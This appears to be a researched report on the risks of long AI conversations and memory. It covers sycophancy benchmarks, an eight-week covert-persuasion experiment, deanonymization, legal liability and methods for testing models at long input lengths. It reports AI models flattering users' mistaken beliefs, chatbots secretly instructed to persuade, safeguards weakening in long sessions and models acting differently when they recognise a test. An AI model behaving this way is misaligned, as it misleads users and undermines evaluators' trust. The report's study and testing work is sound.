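| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
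| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

In three of the five models, the short profile had a much larger effect on sycophancy than the long conversations from which it came, so length can't explain the difference. A profile puts the user's traits in one place, and the researchers also instructed the model to use it for personalisation, which may have made it more agreeable. Length may matter in some models, since unrelated conversations with no information about the user made Llama 4 Scout 15 points more sycophantic and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9 points. The figures for Llama are less certain because it produced gibberish with many of the long contexts, and the researchers excluded those responses.

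Results from two other benchmarks also suggest that memory contributes to sycophancy. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models between 4 and 16 stored memories, including a belief or trait of the user, then asked a question that called for an objective answer. The memories led the median model to give a sycophantic answer in about 97% of cases. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 59%.

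These rates overstate how often a user would get such an answer. The researchers searched automatically for cases in which models failed, and a case counted against a model if any of three answers was sycophantic. If the three answers were independent and all the cases equally hard, GPT-5.2's 59% would mean that about 26% of single answers were sycophantic, and 97% would mean about 69%. The effect is still large, and turning the memories off reduced it substantially. Sorting the memories by subject hardly helped, leaving the failure rate near 95% in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*.

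*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without memory systems on 1,700 cases. On questions that contained a factual error related to the user's interests, GPT-4o mini's score for resisting the error fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it, depending on the memory system. The models' overall scores fell by 26% to 61% with memory, but those scores also cover irrelevant personal remarks and repetitive answers.

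Hu and colleagues also found that the models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention per token as the user's question. A memory is therefore much less exposed to attention dilution than an ordinary sentence in a long document. This is harmful when the memory records a mistaken belief, though useful when it records something like an allergy.

Pulipaka et al. and Jain et al. both warn that agreeable models could create echo chambers, in which people mostly hear their own opinions. This is plausible, but their experiments measured the models' answers, not what users came to believe.

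### Advice and closeness

A few experiments have measured effects on people. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had a memory of earlier sessions for one group, a profile from a questionnaire for another, and no information about the user for a third. If memory makes people attached to a chatbot, the two groups with personalised chatbots should have felt closer to them by the end.

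People's views of how competent and useful the chatbot was, and how close they felt to it, changed over the week mainly because they kept using it. Personalisation affected these views less, although it influenced how people sought advice and shared information. Seeking advice from the chatbot could also change how willing people said they were to ask other people. But because all three groups used a chatbot, the change over time may partly reflect taking part in a daily study about relationships.

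Earlier experiments that Akbulut and colleagues review found more direct social effects. Sycophantic advice made people less inclined to act generously in a conflict, and repeated exposure affected how satisfied they were with their social lives. The experiments mostly measured what people said they felt or intended. The five-day study also involved less than two hours of conversation per person, so extending its results to someone who has confided in a chatbot every evening for a year would be conjecture.

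### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A company that controls a popular chatbot could also use people's long acquaintance with it to influence them deliberately. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about South African politics into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed at once, but they might not notice a subtler attempt made through an assistant they trusted.

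*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion by a chatbot on 3,160 registered voters in three US states. The participants first spent four weeks getting used to a specially built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used the same chatbot without those instructions. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

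| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The hidden arguments had almost no effect, partly because users seldom saw them. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The instructions increased the share of people who saw the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those the argument reached, still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

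The arguments were also weak. A typical hidden attempt contained 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The third of users whose chats offered the most openings met more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but their opinions didn't move further. Repetition over two months did not add up to the large effect many people had feared.

The difference in timing may exaggerate the contrast. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, but many of the hidden arguments were weeks old when their effect was measured. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for these arguments in the previous 24 hours, the hidden instructions had an effect of 0.099, nearly three times the overall figure, although this group was not chosen at random. In a separate test on attitudes to social media, an effect of 0.168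 shrank to 0.101 after three weeks, so some of the open conversation's 21-point effect would probably fade too.

Users exposed to the hidden campaign were also slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. If a company pushed harder, more people would notice.

The result is good evidence against the concern that a few words in a system prompt could shift public opinion without people noticing. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of influence. Participants had used the chatbot for only three months by the end, they knew they were in a study, and few of them had strong feelings about the issue. A companion chatbot that users feel attached to might be more persuasive, but the study did not test one. Velez and colleagues also point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

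### Identifying people from scattered text

Long use of a chatbot also leaves a record that a model can use to infer things the user never stated. Jain and colleagues asked two models to describe each student's political views from two weeks of everyday questions. The students rated 71% of GPT-4.1 Mini's descriptions and 45% of Claude Sonnet 4's as reasonably accurate. These figures may understate what the models could infer, because the models sometimes declined to guess. They may also be inflated, because people tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves. The models' explanations of political topics moved towards a student's opinions only when the model had guessed those opinions correctly.

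Text can also reveal who wrote it. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) found that language models can link pseudonymous accounts to real people on a large scale, and do it better than older methods. Each small detail a person posts raises the chance of a match. The finding concerns public posts, but it is reasonable to infer that the same holds for chatbot histories, since people usually tell a chatbot more about themselves than they would post in public.

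*DelusionEval* had this problem with its own data. The team used software to replace names and other identifiers, and eight members read the excerpts to catch what it had missed. This was feasible for 20 messages at a time. The team did not release the versions with hundreds of earlier messages because it concluded that it could not reliably hide the users' identities. A company that plans to share or sell long chat histories would face the same difficulty with far more text, and deleting the names would not make the histories anonymous.

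## Who is legally responsible when a deployed model causes harm?

A company that offers customers a chatbot is generally legally responsible for what the chatbot tells them, and the model's provider may be liable too. Courts have decided few such cases. In Europe, data protection law already limits what a company may put in a long prompt, but the EU has postponed most of its AI-specific duties for deployers. In the United States, the main lawsuits over long conversations with ChatGPT are still pending.

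### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could claim the discount after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same site that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt brought a small claim in British Columbia.

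In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

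The standard was reasonable care, so the decision doesn't make companies liable for every error. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and a company that could show careful testing might do better. Small-claims decisions also don't bind other courts.

In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a case in which ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled this way partly because ChatGPT warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. The same year, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims over her son's death against both Character.AI and Google, which she said had supplied part of the technology. The ruling suggests that a supplier can face a claim over a product that another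 company runs. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether either company was at fault.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act defines "provider" and "deployer" slightly differently from how engineers use them. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. The system is separate from the model inside it, so an insurer that commissions a claims assistant and launches it under its own name is both the system's provider and its deployer, even if OpenAI or Anthropic supplies the model.

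The Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or set the price of health insurance. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways in which a deployer takes on the provider's duties for such a system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on an existing high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
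- It changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last is the easiest to do by accident. A personnel department that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could become a provider without writing any code.

The original provider must then give the new provider technical documentation and access for testing, and inform it of "known limitations and failure modes". These would presumably include a known weakening of safeguards in long sessions. However, the original provider does not have these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the deployer with a provider's duties but without the information it needs to meet them.

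Fine-tuning a general-purpose model falls under a separate test. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that many modifications don't make a company the provider of the modified model under the European Commission's guidelines. The guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the computation used to train the original, which few deployers would reach. Orrick adds that neither the guidelines nor the AI Act makes clear who must ensure that smaller changes comply. This gap could matter because Goel and colleagues found that even ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's protection of private data.

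### Putting a whole file into a prompt

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) divides responsibility between controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A company that puts customers' files into a model is normally the controller. The model's provider is a processor while it follows the company's instructions, but becomes a controller if it uses the data for its own purposes, such as training.

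Three GDPR principles are directly relevant to long prompts. Purpose limitation means a company may not reuse data in a way incompatible with the reason it collected them. Data minimisation means the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. Storage limitation means the company may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires.

To check whether a repair invoice matches the policy, the model may need only ten pages of the insurance employee's 300-page claim file. Uploading the other 290, including the medical reports, may be convenient, but it isn't necessary for that task. If the task is to assess the whole claim, the full file may well be justified. The GDPR therefore sets no limit on the length of a prompt, but Google Cloud's advice to start by putting everything in is a poor default for personal data.

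Health data need a further legal justification. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this stricter rule can cover data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. A file that never names an illness may therefore need special care, because a model could infer one from a list of purchases.

Persistent memory can lead to personal data being reused for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. If an insurer's assistant stores a customer's back injury while handling a claim and later uses it to draft a sales email, the insurer has probably used the data for an incompatible purpose. The insurer would struggle to defend this by arguing that the model chose the detail, since the insurer decided to give the model both tasks and a shared memory.

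### Erasing data from summaries and memory

People can ask a controller to erase their data, for example because the controller no longer needs it, and the controller normally has a month to respond. The right has exceptions, including when the controller needs the data to meet a legal duty or to deal with a legal claim. An insurer could probably keep the claim file itself while a dispute remained possible, but it would have more trouble justifying leftover copies in an AI system.

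A summary of personal data is still personal data if it relates to someone the company can identify. Suppose an agent reads twelve claim files in one session, and compaction reduces them to a page. The page includes the fact that "the second claimant" has epilepsy, and the agent saves the same fact to persistent memory. Deleting the original file leaves both copies in place, and a search for the claimant's name might find neither. The company would have to know which summaries and memories came from which file, or delete the whole page.

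When controllers erase data, they must also normally tell anyone to whom they disclosed it. A court order can interrupt this process, as the 2025 order to preserve ChatGPT logs did.

Record-keeping duties can conflict with data protection. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. That exception makes it risky to treat the duty as permission to keep every prompt in full.

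### Which AI Act duties apply now

In July 2026, the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates. These are the duties most relevant to language models:

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI | Providers and deployers | Now |
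| Tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious | Providers | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Label deepfakes, and AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed | Deployers | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Tell people about the use of emotion recognition | Deployers | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Oversee and monitor high-risk systems, keep logs and report serious incidents | Deployers | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety law |

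The change also softened the first duty. Companies previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient knowledge, but now they only have to take measures to support it. The rules on when a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system also moved to the later dates.

Of the postponed duties, monitoring is the most relevant to long contexts. Deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, and suspend the system if they have reason to think that normal use presents a serious risk. A deployer that checks only short exchanges could miss a failure that appears only after hours of use. Private companies' high-risk systems already in use before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

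Current legal duties barely address the length of an interaction. A provider must tell people at the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, but the rule sets no schedule for repeating this during a long one. Breaches of the transparency rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Victims can seek compensation under other laws. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for the harm their defective products cause, including medically recognised psychological damage, without proof of negligence. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can also count as a manufacturer.

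### Reminders during long use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a law written with long conversations in mind, places duties on operators that make companion chatbots available to users, regardless of who developed the model. It defines companion chatbots as systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions.

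An operator must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could take it for a human. It must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. For users it knows to be minors, it must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI, take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material, and show a reminder at least every three hours of continuing use. The reminder tells users to take a break and states that the chatbot isn't human.

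Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

A minor who spent two hours a day on Character.AI, as its customers typically do, would never see the three-hour reminder. One who talked for ten hours without a break would see it three times. The law doesn't define when an interaction stops being continuous, so it is unclear whether a short pause resets the clock. It also doesn't specify how far into a conversation the suicide protocol must keep working.

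The law does not cover a chatbot used only for customer service, but it might cover a general assistant with persistent memory, because such an assistant can sustain a relationship even if the company sells it as a work tool.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, extends the reminders to adults. At the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during it, operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general enforces the law, whereas California lets injured users sue. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots requires the chatbot to repeat a similar disclosure when a user returns after more than seven days.

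### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. Their claims are wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that OpenAI had technology to cut off requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the complaint, saying that Raine had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

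MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) includes *Raine* in its list of cases, as well as a suit by Allan Brooks, whose million-word conversation with ChatGPT ended in delusion. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and harmed them or their relatives by reinforcing delusions or endorsing suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination settles where and how the cases proceed, so granting it doesn't mean that the judge accepted any of these allegations.

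Two orders from April 2026 are just as limited. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, because the state cases would not resolve all the claims in the federal suit. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended until a hearing in May, after his former girlfriend alleged that ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her. That order responded to an alleged emergency and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

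In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### State attorneys general and the FTC

In December 2025, attorneys general from dozens of US states and territories wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, warning that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" could break state law. They called for independent audits and asked the companies to notify users who had received harmful outputs. The companies could dispute this interpretation of the law in court.

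On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated and share lawyers but filed separately. The courts could therefore reach different conclusions about much the same claims.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed the same week that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, it wants documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is using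 its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. A subpoena compels a company to provide evidence, and the FTC has announced no finding against either company.

### Does a published warning make the harm foreseeable?

In a negligence case, a court usually asks whether a reasonable company would have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. The company doesn't need to have predicted which user would be harmed. In August 2025, OpenAI stated that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. That statement could count against a deployer that built a companion app on one of OpenAI's models and let people talk to it for hours, because the deployer had public notice of the danger. The problem lay partly in the model's training, so the deployer can't easily claim that the warning applied only to the ChatGPT app.

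A deployer could reply that the warning was too vague to act on, since it gave no failure rate and no length at which safeguards weaken. OpenAI has since released better models, so an old warning may not describe the model in use. Foreseeing that some replies will be worse is also different from foreseeing a death. OpenAI has made a related argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company told a federal court it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

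Even a foreseeable harm doesn't settle liability, because the plaintiff must also show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. American courts sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge: a company should take a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. To take invented figures, suppose that ending very long sessions would cost a deployer $200,000 a year and would prevent a loss of $5 million. The precaution is worth taking if the yearly probability of that loss is above 4%. A deployer that had heard of no problem might reasonably have assumed 1%. A provider's warning, together with measurements such as those in *DelusionEval*, could push a reasonable estimate above 4%. Courts don't apply the formula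 mechanically, but it shows why a warning can matter even if it contains no numbers.

OpenAI published its statement on the day the Raines sued, four months after their son's death, so it isn't evidence that anyone had public notice before he died. It may, however, lead the plaintiffs to ask when OpenAI first knew. A deployer sued over a conversation that took place in late 2026 would find it much harder to claim ignorance.

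The same warning can protect a company from other claims. It is harder to accuse a company of deceiving consumers about a weakness it has admitted, and *Walters* shows that a warning to users can help a provider. But a notice on OpenAI's website does little to warn a teenager using another company's app. If that company read the notice and didn't warn its own users, it would know about the weakness but have little of the legal protection that a warning can give.

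The case for foreseeability is strongest when the product resembles the situation in the warning, as a companion app that encourages long, emotional conversations clearly does. A tool that summarises contracts does not resemble it, so a lawyer who sued the tool's maker over a missed clause would need other evidence, such as published tests showing that models overlook passages in long documents.

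## How can an organisation test a model at the lengths it will meet?

An organisation can measure the actual lengths of its inputs and sessions, then run the same safety tests on the complete product at several of those lengths. A test of 3,600 runs with inputs of up to 500,000 tokens costs about $4,800 at a leading model's prices. Interpreting the results is harder than running the tests, because a product with a 1% failure rate could still pass 300 runs without a failure, and the judge that scores the answers may be less accurate on long inputs.

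Official guidance covers most of the steps but has little on length. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from government bodies in nine countries and the EU. It gives detailed advice on automatic scoring but excludes tests of agents, of safeguards and of how models tend to behave. It mentions context length only as something that can differ between providers of the same model. NIST, the US standards agency, took comments on a similar draft until March 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). ANSI (2026) describes another NIST draft, with a four-stage method for organisations building their own tests.

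The most useful document for a deployer is the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator. IMDA acknowledges that fixed benchmarks work poorly for extended conversations and recommends adding testers who probe the product over many turns. AI Verify Foundation (2025) reports that simulated conversations with an airport's chatbot revealed subtle problems that fixed tests often miss.

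### Real lengths and relevant harms

A company that already runs an assistant can get the lengths from its logs: the tokens in each request, the turns in each session and the number of compactions. It needs only the counts, so it doesn't have to keep the conversations. A company that hasn't launched its assistant yet can run a pilot or count the tokens in a sample of its files.

Testing a model only at the average request length can miss higher failure rates at longer lengths. Suppose 60% of requests to an insurer's claims assistant are about 2,000 tokens long, 30% about 32,000, 9% about 128,000 and 1% about 500,000. If the failure rates at these lengths are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%, the overall rate is just under 0.2%, and the longest 1% of requests account for about 15% of failures. A random sample of 300 requests would contain only about three of the longest, so the insurer has to test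 each length separately.

The next step is to list the harms that matter for the product. IMDA's kit covers false statements, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile instructions. The insurer might worry most about letters that disclose medical details to the wrong people, while the maker of a companion app should start with replies to users in crisis. IMDA suggests considering how severe and how likely each harm would be. The likelihood depends partly on whether a person checks the output. Each harm needs its own test cases and a definition of failure.

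### Building the grid

The insurer can test its concern about medical details by having the assistant read a claim file and write a letter to a repair firm in each run. The file contains a medical detail that the letter should leave out. The insurer tests files of 2,000, 32,000, 128,000 and 500,000 tokens, with the detail near the start, in the middle or near the end. That makes 12 combinations, or cells, and 3,600 runs at 300 per cell. The same medical details should appear in every cell, because otherwise harder cases at one length could be mistaken for an effect of length.

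If the test concerns an instruction, the instruction should appear in the same part of the context as it does in the product. Hadeliya and colleagues put padding before the task to imitate a history of earlier work, and after the task to imitate a user who adds material later.

The text added to lengthen a test should come from files like those the assistant will receive. Random words are easy to control, but they may reveal to the model that it is being tested. The International Network warns that models may behave differently when the input suggests a test, and that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Meaningless filler is still useful as a comparison, as in the coding sessions of Ding and colleagues, because it separates the effect of real content from that of length.

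The test runs should use the complete product, including its system prompt, memory, tools and filters. Testing the model alone can overstate the product's risk, because a filter would have caught some failures, or understate it, because memory would have supplied more private details to leak. If the product fails, the insurer can switch off one component at a time to find the cause, as IMDA suggests. The insurer should also test through the provider it will use, since the same model can perform differently across providers.

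In tests of harmful requests, the refusal rate alone can be misleading, as it was with padded inputs. The organisation should also report how much harm the product did, how many harmless tasks it completed, and whether it acted before refusing.

### What the grid costs

The four lengths add up to 662,000 tokens. With three positions and 300 runs per cell, each length is run 900 times, so the test uses 662,000 × 900 input tokens, or about 596 million. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI charges $10 for GPT-6 Astra but doubles the rate for inputs above 272,000 tokens.

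| Input length | Input tokens in 900 runs | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.8 million | $14 | $18 |
| 32,000 | 28.8 million | $230 | $288 |
| 128,000 | 115.2 million | $922 | $1,152 |
| 500,000 | 450 million | $3,600 | $9,000 |
| All | 595.8 million | $4,766 | $10,458 |

Letters of 1,000 tokens each would add $144 with Fable 5.2. These prices cover one harm, so testing five harms separately would cost about five times as much. Anthropic halved all prices for batch processing on Fable 5.1, and the same discount on Fable 5.2 would cut $4,766 to $2,383.

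Prompt caching can also save money. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, then $0.20 per million tokens to reuse it, a fortieth of the normal price. A cache can reuse a text only up to the first difference, so the saving depends on where the medical detail is. Suppose the insurer uses one file at each length and inserts 300 different details in turn. The four cells cost about $46 with the detail at the end, because nearly the whole file is reusable, about $817 with it in the middle, and the full $1,589 with it at the start. The total for the three positions together is about $2,450.

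Using only 30 details and running each ten times would cut the total to about $420, because the cache could then reuse whole inputs. But the repeated runs would be weaker evidence.

It is more expensive to test sessions because the model rereads the whole context at every turn. If a session grows evenly to 500,000 tokens over 200 turns, the model reads about 50 million tokens in total. At Fable 5.2's normal price, that costs $402 per session, or about $120,000 for 300 sessions. If the turns come less than five minutes apart, caching lets each turn reuse everything before it, which reduces the cost to about $15 per session, or about $4,500 for 300.

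### What 300 runs without a failure show

If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model completes n independent test runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. This approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 300 clean runs, the limit is 1%. An assistant that leaked a medical detail in one of every hundred letters would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 runs, and if it wrote 100,000 such letters a year, it would leak about 1,000 times. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

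Smaller tests leave more room for error. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If every prompt passes, the true failure rate could still be 6% to 10% for the narrow topic and 1.5% to 3% for the wider one. IMDA also says it takes roughly 10,000 prompts to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence, but the correct figure is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is only 63%.

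One failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%. The limit also applies to only one cell at a time. If none of the 12 cells has a failure and the insurer wants 95% confidence about all of them together, the limit for each is about 1.8%.

The rule assumes independent runs, so the $420 version of the test is weaker. If ten runs with the same detail tend to give the same result, with a correlation of 0.5, then 300 runs provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. A test with no failures would then still be consistent with a failure rate of 5.5%. Using one file at each length causes a similar problem, because the assistant might handle that file unusually well. NIST recommends statistical models that separate differences between test items from variation between repeated runs, and has demonstrated them on 22 language models.

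Comparing two lengths also requires many runs. With 300 runs at each length, a fall in safe answers from 95% to 90% would probably be a real change, but a fall from 99% to 98% could easily be due to chance.

### Constant risk and rising risk

A long session can fail more often than a short one even if the model gets no worse as the session goes on, because there are more chances to fail. If the risk is 0.1% at every turn, the chance of at least one failure in 200 turns is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%.

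Another model might become less safe as the session goes on. Suppose its risk rises steadily from almost nothing to 0.2% at turn 200. It also fails in about 18% of sessions, so a test that records only whether each session failed can't distinguish the two. Counting when the first failure occurs can. These are the expected numbers of first failures in 300 sessions:

| Turns | Constant risk | Rising risk |
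|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 15 | 4 |
| 51 to 100 | 14 | 11 |
| 101 to 150 | 13 | 17 |
| 151 to 200 | 13 | 23 |

The choice of remedy depends on whether the risk per turn is constant or rises during a session. If the company replaces each 200-turn session with four fresh sessions of 50 turns, the total risk stays at 18% in the constant case but falls to about 5% in the rising case, provided that a fresh session returns the model to its starting state.

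Testers estimate the risk at a given turn by dividing the number of sessions that first failed there by the number that reached it without failing. They should record later failures in the same session separately, because a bad reply stays in the context and may lead to more bad replies.

Logs from real users can give a misleading picture of the effect of session length, since people who continue for 200 turns may have harder problems or be in greater distress than those who leave after five. Testers can avoid this problem by putting the same question to copies of a session from different points, as Ding and colleagues did, or by varying the history before a fixed message, as in *DelusionEval*. They also need a fresh session for comparison. Drift in coding sessions often appeared early and then stayed level, so comparing turn 50 with turn 200 could miss it.

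### Judges that fail on long inputs

The organisation has to check whether each of the 3,600 letters leaks the medical detail. If the detail is an invented policy code, a text search will find it but will miss hints. For most other harms, human readers or a language model must judge the output.

The judge that Lu and colleagues built from three copies of GPT-4o mini was right 92% of the time, compared with 86.0% for a single copy and 83.6% for the larger GPT-4o. The researchers explain that a reply can repeat dangerous material from a document to show how to defend against it, and a judge that misreads the document may label the reply unsafe. Newer judges are probably better, but the documents in this test were far shorter than the longest files in the grid.

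Even 92% accuracy is too low for measuring rare failures. Suppose 1% of replies are unsafe, and the judge labels 92% of both safe and unsafe replies correctly. In 300 runs it would flag about 27 replies, of which only about three would be unsafe. People therefore have to read the flagged replies before reporting a failure rate.

Missed failures are harder to notice. If a judge catches only half of them, a clean result on 300 tests allows a failure rate of up to 2% instead of 1%, because the rule of three becomes 3/(300 × 0.5). The judge can also create a false trend. Suppose the true failure rate is 5% at every length, but the judge catches 90% of failures on short inputs and 50% on long ones. Ignoring false alarms, the measured rate drops from 4.5% to 2.5%, and the product appears safer on long inputs. This is a realistic danger because guardrails often lose recall as documents grow.

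The International Network recommends checking judges against human judgements on a representative sample. The sample must include every length in the grid and enough known failures to measure how many the judge misses. A judge that catches all of 50 known failures at one length could still have a true miss rate of 6% there.

Giving the judge less to read also helps. Ding and colleagues showed their judge only the question and the reply, not which kind of session had come before. For the insurer's letters, the judge needs the letter and the medical detail, but not the other 499,000 tokens. Checking whether a summary left out something important is harder, because the judge has to know what was in the document.

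Testers should keep the same judge throughout, because a change of judge could be mistaken for a change in the model. In Ding and colleagues' comparison, agreement between judges was only 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. IMDA warns that judges may also prefer longer answers, which is a particular problem if the product's replies get longer during a session.

### Limits for release and repeat tests

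The organisation should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results. IMDA advises setting a limit of zero failures for the most serious harms, such as illegal content or bad advice about self-harm. For other harms, the limit can be based on the previous version's results or on how well people do the same job. The organisation can change a limit afterwards if it has evidence for the change and records it.

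Litmus, a service that Singapore's government agencies use to test their chatbots, has 1,600 prompts. By default it requires 95% safe responses, although a single grave failure still calls for an investigation. One overall percentage isn't enough for long inputs. In the earlier example, the insurer's assistant would be more than 99.8% safe overall but still fail on 3% of its longest files. The insurer should therefore set a limit for each cell. If only the 500,000-token cells fail, it can release the product with a lower maximum input length.

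Teams often respond to a failure by changing the system prompt and testing again. If they keep using the same cases, they may end up with a prompt that works only on those cases. The International Network suggests, as a starting point, using 70% to 80% of the cases for these adjustments and reserving the rest for the final test. To reserve 300 cases at that ratio, the insurer would need 1,000 to 1,500 in total.

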